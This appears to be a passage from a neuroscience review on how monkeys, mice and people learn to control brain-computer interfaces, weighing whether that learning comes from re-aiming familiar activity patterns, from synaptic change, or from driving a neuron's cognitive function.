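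Intermediate explanations fitted less well. A shift about 15 percent of the way to full realignment would have matched the monkeys' performance, but the patterns they used for each direction had changed much more than that. The monkeys had also started using patterns for a given direction that had previously belonged to other directions, so they had not just dropped the ones that no longer worked. The sessions with the most learning showed a slight hint of realignment, so reassociation may not have been the only process.

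### Could the monkeys have tried harder?

In *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on this work, Galgali and Mante point out that the conclusion assumes the monkeys were doing their best. A monkey that gets enough juice with its old patterns may not try to produce new ones, and its unchanged repertoire would then reflect its motivation rather than the limits of its brain.

The monkeys seem to have cared how well they did. Galgali and Mante point out that many different reassociations would have worked to some degree, and the monkeys chose those that moved the cursor most accurately. Yu and his collaborators also found that the repertoire did not change more in sessions where a change would have brought a larger benefit. This evidence is not conclusive, because choosing the best of the old patterns may take no extra effort, while producing stronger ones might. Galgali and Mante accept that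 one cannot completely exclude the possibility that the monkeys lacked the motivation to produce new patterns.

One account of the motor cortex suggests why reassociation might be easier than realignment. In this account, an input sets the network's starting state, and the connections within the network turn that state into a sequence of activity. Reassociation only requires changing which starting state is used for each target. Realignment would require changing the connections that govern the sequence, and networks with many internal loops are hard to train because it is difficult to work out which connection caused an error.

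Further evidence for a stable repertoire comes from variation in activity that doesn't affect the cursor's velocity. According to a commentary from the Computational and Biological Learning Lab in Cambridge, Hennig and colleagues tried to predict this variation. Their predictions were inaccurate when they assumed that the brain keeps unnecessary firing to a minimum. They did much better by assuming that the motor cortex draws its patterns from a fixed repertoire, regardless of which part of the activity the decoder uses.

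### Neurons that have no effect on the reward

An animal may reuse an activity pattern without reusing the intention that originally went with it. Yu and his collaborators assumed that the monkey intended to move the cursor straight toward the target, and by this measure they found that an old pattern went with a new intention. They could not observe whether the monkey was thinking of the old arm movement when it produced the pattern. This question is crucial for the re-aiming view, which holds that the neurons still signal what they did before.

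Hwang, Bailey and Andersen (2013) tested this view in *Volitional Control of Neural Activity Relies on the Natural Motor Repertoire* by recording neurons that had no influence on the reward. If a monkey earns juice by planning a different reach, every neuron that helps plan reaches should change its firing accordingly. If the monkey has learned to control the rewarded neuron alone, the others should, on average, fire as before, because their firing doesn't affect the reward.

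The recordings came from the parietal reach region, which lies behind the motor cortex and contains cells that mainly signal where an animal plans to reach. A light flashed on one of two opposite sides, and the monkey waited about 1.3 seconds. In the ordinary task, it then reached to where the light had been. In the BCI tasks, it made no reach, and the firing of one neuron during the wait determined the reward. At first, the neuron had to fire more for the light it preferred in the ordinary task. The rule then reversed, and the neuron had to fire more for the other light. Neither monkey had ever practised reaching away from a light.

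To measure the reversal, Hwang and colleagues used an index:

I = ½ (1 − Δ_reversed/Δ_original)

Each Δ is the neuron's average firing rate for one light minus its average rate for the other, measured under either the original or the reversed rule. A neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second for one light and 10 for the other under the original rule has a Δ of 10. If both rates stay the same under the reversed rule, I is 0. If they swap, Δ becomes −10 and I is 1.

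Monkey Y took about ten days to learn the reversal with its first pair of lights. Over all 28 sessions its best performance averaged 77 percent correct, and the rewarded neurons had an average index of 0.85. Of 124 other neurons, 74 also reversed their preference on successful attempts, and the median index was 0.70. On failed attempts the median for the same neurons was 0.38, so they tended to reverse when the rewarded neuron did. Monkey G stayed at about 57 percent correct, but 22 of its 32 unrewarded neurons also reversed on successful attempts. Monkey G's result is weaker because many successes are luck when a monkey performs only slightly above chance. Sorting the attempts by what the rewarded neuron did will then also pick out moments when its neighbours happened to fluctuate with it.

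Monkey Y's learning also carried over to new situations. With two of three new pairs of lights, and with different neurons controlling the reward, it got more than 80 percent correct in the first session. This is consistent with the monkey having learned to plan a reach away from the light, because if it had learned to control one particular cell, it would have had to start again each time.

Hwang and colleagues then made the reward depend on two neurons, one of which had to keep its preference while the other reversed. Planning the opposite reach no longer worked, because it would have reversed both. Monkey Y still learned the task in 9 of 14 sessions, averaging 91 percent correct. Earlier that day the monkey had made ordinary reaches to eight targets, and in those recordings Hwang and colleagues could always find two reaches whose normal activity satisfied the new rule. In one session these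 were reaches 45 degrees counterclockwise from the first light and 135 degrees counterclockwise from the second. When the target decoded from the rewarded neurons was one of these substitutes, the target decoded from the unrewarded neurons matched it in 30 percent of attempts. The agreement was only 28 percent when the monkey was planning an ordinary reach to a visible target, so the low figure reflects poor decoding from so few cells.

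These results suggest that animals may easily meet demands that look arbitrary to an experimenter by using activity patterns they already have. When reward depends on a single cell, as in the paralysed-wrist experiment, some familiar movement will usually meet the demand, so the limits of the animal's repertoire show only when reward depends on a combination of cells. Hwang and colleagues tested at most two rewarded neurons and caution that the motor cortex, where cells respond to force and posture as well as to goals, may learn differently.

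*Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* (Ferrea, Morel and Gail, 2025) extended the comparison to several brain areas at once. Two monkeys moved a cursor in three dimensions, and the experimenters then rotated its path by 30 degrees. The monkeys corrected for the rotation within a session of a few hundred attempts. Neurons in the frontal lobe that did not feed the decoder changed along with those that did. So did neurons in the parietal reach region, even in sessions where none of that region's cells controlled the cursor. In both regions, the activity fitted the corrected command better than the cursor movement the monkey saw. This widespread change would be expected if the monkeys were planning a different movement, and re-aiming is an obvious way to correct for a rotation alone.

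### Asking the subject

People, unlike monkeys, can report what they were trying to do. In *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*, Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2019) studied a woman who had been paralysed for six years by a high spinal cord injury. Electrodes in her anterior intraparietal area, another part of the parietal cortex, recorded single neurons while she tried to move her right wrist. The researchers told her to use only that wrist, and after each attempt she said which direction she had tried to move it in.

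The experiment began with the same reversal that Hwang and colleagues had used. In the first two sessions and the start of the third, the participant got only 21 percent right. She reported that she was still mostly aiming at the target, though she had also tried other things, such as faster movements. Then she discovered that she should aim the other way, and her score rose to 84 percent. Of 91 unrewarded neurons that had distinguished between the two targets, 80 reversed their preference. Her reported intention, the rewarded neuron and its neighbours all changed in the same way, which is stronger evidence for re-aiming than neural recordings alone can give.

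She averaged 78 percent over 15 sessions when two neurons were rewarded and some other pair of wrist movements would satisfy the rule. In one session, she said she mostly aimed at target 3 when target 1 appeared and at target 7 when target 4 appeared. Recordings of both rewarded and unrewarded neurons indicated the same substitutions.

Sakellaridi and colleagues then looked for a rule that no wrist movement would satisfy. Using recordings of the two neurons during attempted movements in all eight directions, a computer searched for a dividing line between rewarded and unrewarded firing that would leave at least one target for which no direction would work. In the session they describe in detail, the best direction would have earned a reward about 65 percent of the time for the difficult target, and she succeeded about 50 percent of the time. She said she had tried various directions and none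 seemed to help. Over six sessions, her success with such targets fell from 89 percent under the ordinary rule to 50 percent under the difficult one. For the other target in each pair, which still had a solution, her success was 94 percent under the ordinary rule and 87 percent under the difficult one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Her failure supports the view because it occurred when the rule required activity patterns outside her existing repertoire. But this was one person, with about an hour for each new rule, and Sakellaridi and colleagues say that longer training might have succeeded. The instruction to use only her right wrist made the experiment interpretable, but it also kept her from trying a movement of the foot or the other hand, which might have produced the necessary firing. The result therefore shows that an hour was not enough for her to control the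 two neurons independently of her wrist intentions, but leaves open whether her brain could produce the required firing patterns.

### A theory of re-aiming

A 2025 theoretical study describes re-aiming mathematically and examines how much of the BCI literature it can explain. The motor cortex contains trillions of synapses, the connections between neurons, and an animal learning a BCI has no information about the decoder. Learning by changing the synapses and seeing whether reward increased would be far too slow to explain why monkeys often learn within a few hundred attempts.

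In the theory, the animal leaves the motor cortex as it is and changes only a few command variables, written θ. These might stand for the direction and speed of an intended reach. They drive a group of upstream neurons,

u = φ(Uθ)

where U is a fixed table of weights and φ replaces negative values with zero, since a firing rate can't be negative. The upstream neurons in turn drive a network that stands for the motor cortex, whose internal connections are also fixed. After one second, a linear decoder of the kind introduced earlier, y = Dr + c, reads the network's firing rates r. Learning consists of finding the θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

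|y(θ) − y*|² + γ|u(θ)|²

The first term is the squared distance between the readout and the target readout y*. The second is a penalty on upstream firing, weighted by γ, that excludes solutions requiring impossibly high rates. An animal that adjusts two command variables has to find only two numbers for each target, however many synapses lie between those variables and the cursor. The theorists estimate that this can shrink the search by a factor of up to a billion.

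A simulation of the experiment by Sadtler and colleagues used 100 within-manifold and 100 outside-manifold decoders. Adjusting the two variables that were active during calibration was enough to reach the targets with the within-manifold decoders, but most targets remained out of reach with the outside-manifold decoders.

The simulation also suggests that this limit comes from using too few command variables rather than from the wiring of the recorded network, which Sadtler and colleagues had taken the manifold to reflect. The model's wiring allows many patterns outside the manifold, but adjusting only two command variables never produces them. When the theorists let about 15 to 20 variables change and kept the connections the same, the network handled outside-manifold decoders about as well as it had handled within-manifold decoders with two variables. Monkeys can learn outside-manifold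 decoders over many days of training, and on this account they may be discovering additional commands rather than rewiring the motor cortex.

The theory also led to a prediction that nobody had tested. Because firing rates can rise a long way but can't fall below zero, the patterns that two commands can reach form a cone that widens in the direction of the network's average activity. With an altered decoder, the cursor can therefore move faster in some directions than in others, and passing the average activity through the decoder predicts which. The theorists checked this in existing data from 46 within-manifold sessions with three monkeys. The further a target lay from the predicted direction, the more slowly the monkeys moved the cursor toward it (a correlation of −0.41, compared with −0.66 in the model). The correlation is moderate and other influences must matter, but the theorists derived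 the effect from the model before looking for it in the recordings.

The conditioning of single neurons fits into the same framework. The theorists drew 500 random pairs of model neurons and tested whether two command variables could make one cell fire more than the other, as Fetz and Baker's monkeys had learned to do. The variables could do this for at least one cell in most pairs, and for either cell in many. This was hardest for pairs whose firing was already strongly correlated, as an experiment with mice had also found. Firing one cell and not its neighbour therefore doesn't prove that an animal can control cells individually. The theorists also argue that re-aiming with additional variables can reproduce some of the changes that other researchers attribute to local rewiring.

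That flexibility is also a weakness, because the theory does not specify what as many as twenty command variables would stand for. If there are only two, they can plausibly stand for the direction and speed of a reach, so it is clear which intention a neuron's activity stays related to. A larger set could include posture, attention or something with no ordinary name, which makes the claim that the neuron has kept its function much harder to test. Models in which synapses in the motor cortex change can also reproduce most of the same findings, though none has reproduced all of them. The theorists expect that real animals use both methods. Their own model does not include some changes that appear late in training, such as unrewarded neurons falling silent.

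The largest omission is how the animal finds the right commands. The theorists calculated the best θ by computer, which in the simplest cases meant trying a dense set of possibilities and keeping the best. An animal has to find it from a few hundred noisy attempts. If it did so by changing synapses in some area upstream of the motor cortex, the original problem would just move to that area. The theorists suggest that the upstream area might instead hold the current command in its ongoing activity and update it after each success or failure, so that no synapses would have to change during the task. They leave this idea for future work.

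## The view that learning changes the connections of the rewarded neurons

An animal could also make a neuron fire more by changing the synapses that drive it, which re-aiming does not do. The upward cell, for example, averages 30 spikes per second when the monkey plans an upward reach. If the synapses that carry this plan to the cell grew stronger, the same plan might produce 40. If synapses from neurons that fire before leftward reaches grew stronger instead, the cell's preferred direction would turn toward the left.

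A neuron can keep its function even when its connections change. A cell that prefers upward movement may simply respond to it more strongly. But if the cell's preferred direction turns, it will respond most to a different movement. Judging this view therefore requires asking how the brain could find the right synapses, whether they change, and how the change affects the neuron's tuning.

### One reward for millions of neurons

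When an animal receives a drop of juice, millions of its neurons have just been firing. The reward may have depended on one of them, but the juice doesn't identify which. Working out which neurons or connections should change to earn more reward is called credit assignment, and any account in which learning changes synapses has to explain how the brain does it.

The brain might broadcast a single signal to large areas, or it might send each neuron its own. If the reward requires neuron A to fire more and neuron B to fire less, a broadcast signal after a success might be +1 for both, while neuron-specific signals could be +1 for A and −1 for B. Researchers call neuron-specific signals "vectorized" because together they form a list with one number per neuron. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, uses such signals. Neuroscientist Mark Harnett, quoted by MIT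 Brain and Cognitive Sciences in March 2026, says that learning from a broadcast signal works but is inefficient, since every neuron and synapse gets the same one.

### Learning from a broadcast signal

A broadcast signal can nevertheless single out one neuron's synapses if each synapse keeps a brief record of its own activity. The simplest rule of this kind is

Δw = η × d × e

Here Δw is the change in the strength of a synapse, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The eligibility trace e records how much the two connected neurons have recently been active together. The reward signal d is the same for all synapses. It is measured relative to its average, so it is negative when rewards are scarcer than usual.

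For example, suppose each burst of joint activity leaves a trace of 1, and d is either +1 or −1. At a synapse onto the rewarded neuron, joint activity tends to come before a reward, so 7 of 10 traces might coincide with +1 and 3 with −1. With η = 0.01, the synapse grows by 0.04. At a synapse onto an unrelated neuron, about 5 traces coincide with each value, so the changes cancel. If d were always positive, both synapses would grow, which is why the average has to be subtracted.

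Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, tested a more detailed version of this rule. In their version, the trace rises when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and so may have helped make it fire. It falls when the order is reversed. The trace lasts for seconds, so a slightly delayed reward can still affect the synapse.

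One simulation used a network of 3,200 excitatory and 800 inhibitory neurons that fired spontaneously at about 4.6 spikes per second. Each spike of one chosen neuron added a pulse to the reward signal after 200 milliseconds, and all 142,813 synapses between excitatory neurons received that signal. Within 20 simulated minutes, the neuron's rate rose from about 4 to 12 spikes per second, roughly as in the experiments of Fetz and Baker. The average rate of 20 other neurons stayed the same. The network could also raise one neuron's rate while lowering another's, and when the researchers swapped the rewards after ten minutes, both rates changed direction.

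The theory also explains Fetz and Baker's observation that neurons near the rewarded one often change their firing in the same direction. If a neighbour tends to fire along with the rewarded neuron, its spikes also tend to precede reward, so its synapses change in a similar way.

The rule depends on spontaneous firing, since a silent neuron leaves no traces for the reward to act on. Legenstein and colleagues also had to choose a neuron that got much of its input from the network, because the rule worked poorly for cells whose firing came mostly from injected noise. Their reward signal followed every spike after a fixed delay. This is far more informative than an occasional food pellet, though perhaps not so different from the meter that Fetz and Baker's monkeys could watch. The simulation shows that a broadcast signal could be enough to train one neuron, but it doesn't show that monkeys learn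 this way.

The rule strengthens inputs that already tend to make the neuron fire, so it might change a motor cortex cell's tuning by making the cell respond more strongly to the movements it already responded to most. Legenstein and colleagues could not check this because their simulated network made no movements.

### Dopamine and the striatum

Dopamine is an obvious candidate for the broadcast signal. Midbrain cells release it in bursts when an animal receives more reward than it expected. Athalye, Santos and colleagues tested whether dopamine alone, without food or water, could reinforce a pattern of firing (*Evidence for a neural law of effect*, 2018).

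They recorded two small groups of motor cortex neurons in mice and converted the difference between the groups' activity into one of seven tones. Raising group 1's activity while lowering group 2's brought the pitch down to 5 kilohertz, and the opposite pattern brought it up to 19. Before training, the mice produced both of these tones rarely and about equally often. When a mouse reached the low tone, light pulses activated its midbrain dopamine cells for two seconds. The high tone did not trigger the light pulses.

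Over four daily sessions, ten mice with light-sensitive dopamine cells came to produce the low tone more often. Six control mice, which got the same light but had no light-sensitive protein in those cells, did not. The stimulation did not reinforce any particular visible movement, so the mice were probably not just repeating a movement that accompanied the pattern.

Athalye and colleagues then divided each neuron's variation in firing into a private part and a part shared with other neurons. In the five mice that learned best, the shared part grew among the neurons that controlled the tone but not among other recorded neurons. It did not grow in the five poorer learners. By the fourth session, the increase correlated strongly with learning (r = 0.86). Stronger common inputs to the rewarded neurons would explain this. But the analysis used only firing data, and neurons can also start to vary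 together because an upstream area sends them different activity through unchanged synapses.

Much of the brain's dopamine acts in the striatum, a deep structure that receives input from nearly all of the cortex and helps select actions. Koralek and colleagues (2012), discussed in a review by Sakurai and colleagues, trained rodents to control the pitch of a tone with motor cortex neurons. As the animals learned, more striatal neurons changed their firing around the moment of success, and activity in the striatum became more closely related to activity in the motor cortex. Many synapses need proteins called NMDA receptors to change their strength, and deleting these receptors from the striatum impaired learning. The animals also adjusted their behaviour when the experimenters changed the value of the reward or its link to the tone, so they were acting for the reward and not out of habit.

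The same arrangement may serve other parts of the cortex. The AAU, an association of American research universities, describes an experiment in which rats controlled a tone with neurons in the visual cortex. The rats learned equally well in darkness and in light, and the activity recorded in the striatum again changed as they learned.

These findings are strong evidence that such learning requires some synaptic change, but weaker evidence about where the decisive change occurs. If an animal learns by trying out familiar intentions, something has to strengthen its tendency to choose the rewarded ones, and the striatum is well placed to do that. Blocking synaptic change in the striatum would then stop the animal from learning to re-aim, even if no synapse onto a rewarded neuron ever changed.

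### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite effects

Neuron-specific signals would be better evidence that the brain identifies the rewarded cells. Theorists have suggested looking for them in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives input. In the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex, input from the senses or from earlier stages of processing arrives mainly near the cell body, while input from other, often higher, areas arrives mainly on branches near the brain's surface. A teaching signal could therefore reach these surface branches without being confused with the input the neuron is processing.

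In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in six mice. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint. In ordinary learning, nobody knows which neurons should fire more for an animal to improve. A BCI removes this difficulty because the experimenters decide how each neuron's activity affects the reward.

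The experimenters chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain, and divided them at random into an "up" group and a "down" group of four or five cells each. The two groups were intermingled. A fluorescent protein made active neurons glow brighter under a microscope. The average activity of the up group minus that of the down group set the angle of a striped pattern on a screen, which rotated in 15-degree steps from vertical to horizontal. A mouse that reached horizontal within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The experimenters set the threshold for reward so that activity from before training would have succeeded half the time.

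The mice's success rate averaged 63 percent over the first eight days and 80 percent over the next six. As they improved, activity in the down group fell, while activity in the up group stayed at about its original level. Other neurons that had started at a similar level of activity showed a change in between. Activity fell most in the cells that were most active at the start, and Francioni and colleagues think the mice may have found a solution that saves energy.

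To detect signals in the dendrites, the researchers measured activity at two points on each neuron's main upper branch, one close to the cell body and one further up. Large events near the body usually came with large events further up, so they fitted a straight line to this relation and measured departures from it. Suppose an event of size 10 near the body usually comes with one of size 8 further up. If the upper event measures 11, the departure is +3, and the upper dendrite has amplified the event. If it measures 5, the departure is −3.

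When the stripes turned toward the target, upper dendrites in the up group were amplified relative to those in the down group. When the stripes turned away, the pattern reversed. This happened in all six mice. A single broadcast signal should instead have affected both groups in the same direction.

The activity of the up neurons turns the stripes toward the target, so these neurons are more active when the stripes approach it. If more active neurons also had relatively stronger dendritic events, the design of the task would explain the result. But measuring departures from the fitted line removes the linear effect of event size, and the opposition remained among neurons that were equally active near the cell body in both periods.

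The opposition between the groups was small, about 0.15 standard deviations in either kind of period. Unrewarded neurons whose activity correlated with one of the groups showed the same pattern as that group. The signals may therefore go to sets of neurons that work together rather than to the exact cells in the decoder. This would fit with the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, in which unrewarded neurons changed along with the rewarded ones.

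It is also uncertain whether the dendritic signals change the neuron's synapses. They might only help the mouse control the stripes from moment to moment, and Francioni and colleagues leave this open. In another experiment, reported in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, mice learned to aim their tongue at the correct one of two spouts, and sometimes tried again after a miss. Activity in the upper dendrites differed between misses that led to a correction and misses that didn't, so some of the activity that follows an error may be related to the next action.

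To test whether learning needs the dendritic signals, Francioni and colleagues used light in a second set of mice to activate inhibitory cells near the brain's surface. The difference between the up and down groups disappeared, and the mice did not learn. Their success rate stayed near chance, at 51 percent early in training and 56 percent late. But the light also cut the rate of events near the cell bodies almost fivefold. The experimenters had recalibrated the task with the light on, so the mice still started with an even chance of success, but there was much less neural activity for any kind of learning to act on. The test shows that the mice could not learn with these cells suppressed, but not that the loss of the neuron-specific signals was the reason.

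### Mapping connections with light

In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) measured whether connections between neurons changed in the motor cortex of mice, which neither the dopamine experiment nor the dendrite experiment did. They trained ten mice in 78 sessions. In each session, the activity of a single neuron moved a water spout toward the mouse's mouth, and a pole on the spout touched the whiskers so the mouse could feel it coming. The mouse had ten seconds to bring the spout within reach. The next session used a different neuron. Hundreds of others were usually in view, so the experimenters could follow the same population from day to day.

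Within 40 trials, or about seven minutes, the mice had learned to increase the rewarded neuron's average activity 2.2-fold. Most of the surrounding neurons changed little in the second before the reward, when the spout was moving fastest. In the median session, the rewarded neuron's increase was larger than that of 86 percent of the other neurons, but in a quarter of the sessions it ranked at or below the 15th percentile.

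Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional control of a one-dimensional robotic actuator by operant conditioning*, found similar selectivity in rats that kept a bottle in front of their mouths by raising and lowering one neuron's firing. Neighbouring neurons changed too, but less, and the rewarded neuron reacted sooner. The experimenters also calculated that a neighbouring neuron would have controlled the bottle less well.

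Selective changes like these don't prove that the synapses onto the rewarded neuron changed. Daie and colleagues showed this by simulating two models of the motor cortex, one in which only the connections between its own neurons could change and one in which only the inputs from other areas could change. Both models learned within tens of trials, and in both the rewarded neuron changed more than most others.

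The models differed in how artificially activating some neurons affected the rest. If learning had strengthened the connection between two motor cortex neurons, their activity became more correlated during the task, and activating one had a larger effect on the other. If only the inputs from elsewhere had changed, two neurons could still become more correlated, but activating one had the same effect on the other as before. A link between changes in correlation and changes in the effect of stimulation would therefore point to learning within the motor cortex.

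Daie and colleagues ran this test in six of the mice. After a session, they used a laser to activate 100 groups of ten neurons, about 20 times each, and measured the response of cells 30 to 100 micrometres away. They repeated this after the next day's session and compared the two sets of responses. Across 12 pairs of sessions and about 82,000 combinations of neuron and target, stimulation tended to have a stronger effect where neurons had become more correlated during the task, as predicted.

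This is the most direct evidence for the view so far, because the experimenters measured the influence of neurons on one another rather than only inferring it from their firing. But the link was very weak. The correlation was 0.06, so changes in task activity accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variation in how the connections changed. Even on a single day, the correlation between shared activity and the effect of stimulation was only 0.09. With so many combinations, even a tiny relation is statistically clear. Noise probably hides part of the true relation, since each estimate rests on about 20 repetitions. The correlations also don't measure how much of the mice's learning the changed connections explain.

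The result doesn't exclude changes upstream either. A simulated network that changed both its internal connections and its inputs gave an intermediate result, so finding local change doesn't show whether the inputs changed too. Light-evoked activity can also pass through several neurons, and some of it may leave the motor cortex and return, so changes elsewhere on such a loop could look like local ones.

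Connections might also drift overnight for reasons unrelated to reward, altering both the correlations and the responses to light. Comparing these changes with those on days without conditioning would help to rule this out. In a further analysis, changes in firing within the session also predicted how connections had changed, which makes drift alone less likely.

In that analysis, the connections that strengthened involved neurons active in the seconds before a trial began. Neurons already active in this period gained influence over neurons that became active in it, and these newly active neurons gained influence over the whole population. The mice also got the spout to their mouths sooner on trials that followed more of this preparatory activity. Daie and colleagues had expected stronger connections from neurons active just before the reward onto neurons that became more active then, including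 the rewarded one, but they didn't find this.

In a small model with connection changes of this kind, the rewarded neuron crossed the threshold for moving the spout. But the extra drive in the model also raised activity across the population, whereas in most sessions the mice's neurons changed selectively. So the model explains how the mice could get more water but does not fully explain why the rewarded neuron stood out. The best evidence for local change therefore does not show that the change is concentrated on the rewarded neuron's own inputs, which the simplest form of this view predicts.

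### Is synaptic change fast enough?

Re-aiming theorists object that synaptic learning is too slow. This objection is strong against changing one synapse at a time, but weaker against a rule like the one Legenstein and colleagues simulated, where every synapse uses the same reward signal at once. In their simulation, one neuron learned within minutes.

But rewarding one neuron is the easiest case for such a rule. When dozens of neurons affect the cursor, some of the rewards that follow a neuron's activity are caused by other neurons, so the rule needs many more attempts to distinguish the synapses that helped from those that didn't. Neuron-specific signals would reduce this problem. But the mice in which Francioni and colleagues found these signals improved over days, so the results don't show that the signals make learning fast.

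Daie and colleagues cite experiments in brain slices and in living animals in which synapses changed within seconds, so fast change is biologically possible. Other changes in these circuits take longer. Sakurai and colleagues describe an implant that stimulated one site in a monkey's motor cortex whenever a neuron at a neighbouring site fired. After a day or more, stimulating the neuron's site had a different effect on the body, and the difference lasted for over a week. It appeared only when the stimulation followed the spike within 50 milliseconds, which suggests that the timing of activity had altered connections. *Coupling between motor cortex and striatum increases during sleep* reports that when rats practised a skilled movement over a long period, the coupling between the two areas grew during sleep between training sessions, not during practice.

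The mice in the light experiment learned in minutes, but the experiment can't show whether their connections changed that quickly. Its maps were made about a day apart, so the connections could have changed during the session, overnight, or both. Mapping the same neurons immediately before and after one session would be a better test. If the connections changed during the session, the objection about speed would be much weaker. If they changed only overnight, the mice must first have learned in some other way, perhaps by re-aiming, and the new connections might have made the solution easier to find the next day.

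The two sides are closer than the dispute over speed suggests. Daie and colleagues think that learning adjusts a limited preparatory network and leaves most of the motor cortex unchanged. This would help explain why their mice learned quickly and why the monkeys of Sadtler and colleagues struggled with decoders that required unfamiliar combinations of firing. Re-aiming is compatible with synapses in the motor cortex helping to store the new starting state, as long as the rest of the network responds to that state as usual. Supporters of local change could also accept that animals start by trying familiar patterns and that the striatum helps them choose.

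They would still disagree about whether the rewarded neuron responds differently to the same intention, and none of these experiments measured that. The mice that moved the spout did not make a set of ordinary reaches before and after training, and the cells that Francioni and colleagues rewarded were outside the motor cortex. A neuron could gain stronger inputs, fire twice as much when its firing is rewarded with water, and still prefer the same direction of movement.

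## The view that driving a neuron also drives its function

If a neuron responds to pictures of a friend, a person rewarded whenever that neuron fires can earn the reward by thinking of the friend. On this view, the neuron's function increases along with its firing.

This view resembles re-aiming, with the added claim that the attention, memory or thought that usually goes with the firing should also increase. An experimenter should be able to measure that increase separately from the firing.

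The view is most plausible outside the motor cortex. Experimenters can lock an elbow or paralyse a wrist to prevent the usual movement, but a motionless animal can still attend to one side of a screen or recall a place. Because these processes need no movement, the view is also hard to test. Astrand, Wardak and Ben Hamed (2014), in *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces*, point out that experimenters can infer such processes only indirectly, from measures like reaction times and detection rates. The relevant neurons often carry sensory and motor signals too, so a higher firing rate doesn't show which process has increased.

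### Attention without eye movements

The frontal eye field, an area of the prefrontal cortex, helps control where an animal looks. Stimulating a site there with enough current makes the eyes jump to a particular place. Squire, Noudoost and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal Contributions to Visual Selective Attention*, report that some neurons in this area respond when something appears in one part of the visual field (the cell's receptive field), some fire just before the eyes move there, and most do both. Many also fire more when a monkey attends to that place without looking at it. A monkey that raises the firing of one of these cells might therefore be attending to the cell's receptive field or preparing to look there.

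Schafer and Moore (2011), in *Selective Attention from Voluntary Control of Neurons in Prefrontal Cortex*, tested whether driving a neuron also drives its function. They recorded 94 neurons in two macaques, according to Johnson's news report *Monkey mind control*. Each monkey kept its eyes on a spot in the middle of a blank screen and heard a tone that rose in pitch as the firing rate went up. In "up" blocks it got juice whenever the rate over the last half second exceeded a threshold, and in "down" blocks whenever the rate fell below one. After about three months of training, the monkeys could change the firing significantly at a majority of the recorded sites.

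On some trials, chosen at random, the tone stopped and several shapes appeared. The monkey now got juice for looking at a tilted bar, or for keeping its eyes still if there was no bar. The monkeys missed the bar more often on down trials than on up trials, but only when it was in the cell's receptive field. This is evidence against the idea that they raised their firing by becoming more alert in general, which should have helped them find the bar wherever it appeared. Johnson puts the accuracy advantage of up trials at 16.5 percent. The neurons also distinguished the bar from the other shapes better on up trials.

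The monkeys were no more likely to move their eyes on up trials, and the movements they made had the same measured properties. Attention therefore changed with the firing, apparently without a change in preparation for eye movements.

Schafer and Moore compared raised firing with lowered firing, so the monkeys may have turned their attention toward the receptive field in up blocks, away from it in down blocks, or both. Either way, attention changed with the reward rule. The rule did not require attention, since the juice depended only on the firing rate and there was nothing on the screen to attend to. Attention was just a more convenient way to change the rate than preparing to look away, because the monkey had to keep its eyes on the central spot.

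The result also complicates the idea that a neuron has one function, which reward drives along with its firing. Squire and colleagues report that the monkeys controlled cells related mainly to eye movements about as well as cells that responded mainly to visual stimuli. If the effect on attention held for both kinds, some cells fired more without any sign of the eye-movement function their tuning suggested, so a prediction based on that tuning alone would have been wrong.

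### Control without a test of function

In 2010, Kobayashi, Schultz and Sakagami rewarded monkeys directly for the firing of single neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Sometimes a higher firing rate earned the reward and sometimes a lower one. The neurons' firing changed to meet the requirement without any movement of the body or eyes.

Prefrontal neurons change their firing according to the reward an animal expects, so a monkey that had learned when juice was likely might have shown the "right" firing simply because it was anticipating the juice. Kobayashi and colleagues added a control task to test this, and the results made simple anticipation an unlikely explanation. This helps to establish that the monkeys adjusted their firing to the rule. But the experiment did not identify a mental ability associated with each cell and test whether it improved, so it does not show whether driving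 a neuron also drives its function.

Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Volitional Control of Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, had people move a box on a screen with the firing of one neuron in a memory-related part of the brain. All the participants learned to raise the neuron's firing, and it became less correlated with the firing of its neighbours, so they were evidently not just exciting the whole region. But the neuron had no picture or memory assigned to it, so its higher rate could not show whether any particular thought had become more frequent.

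### Thinking of a picture

Cerf, Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2010), in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, used neurons whose preferred stimuli were known. Their subjects were 12 people with epilepsy whose surgeons had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where the seizures began. According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Moran Cerf interviewed each patient about their interests and assembled about 100 pictures to match. He then looked for neurons that responded strongly to one of the pictures, and chose four neurons in each patient that each responded to a different picture.

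In each trial, the patient briefly saw the target picture, such as one of Marilyn Monroe, and then an even blend of the target and one of the other three pictures. The patient had to make the target clearer by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the blend every tenth of a second, making the target more visible if the target's neuron was firing more strongly than the other picture's neuron.

*An extension of the localist representation theory*, a paper on how single neurons represent concepts, reports that the patients made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 percent. The other picture took over in 202 trials, and time ran out in 66. The target therefore won about 75 percent of the trials in which one picture won. It would have won about half if the patients' efforts made no difference. Patients often succeeded on their first trial.

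Seeing the pictures may account for part of this success. The neurons responded to the pictures, so a clearer target could make its neuron fire more, which would make the target clearer still. A small early lead could then grow by itself. But patients in the Caltech study sometimes recovered when the wrong picture made up 90 percent of the blend. In those trials, their own effort had to overcome the effect of what they saw.

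Caltech also reports that some patients thought of the picture, some said the name aloud and others stared at a detail of the image. Saying the name or staring at a detail may bring the person to mind, but it also changes what the patient hears or sees. The experimenters could not tell from the neuron's firing alone which method a patient was using.

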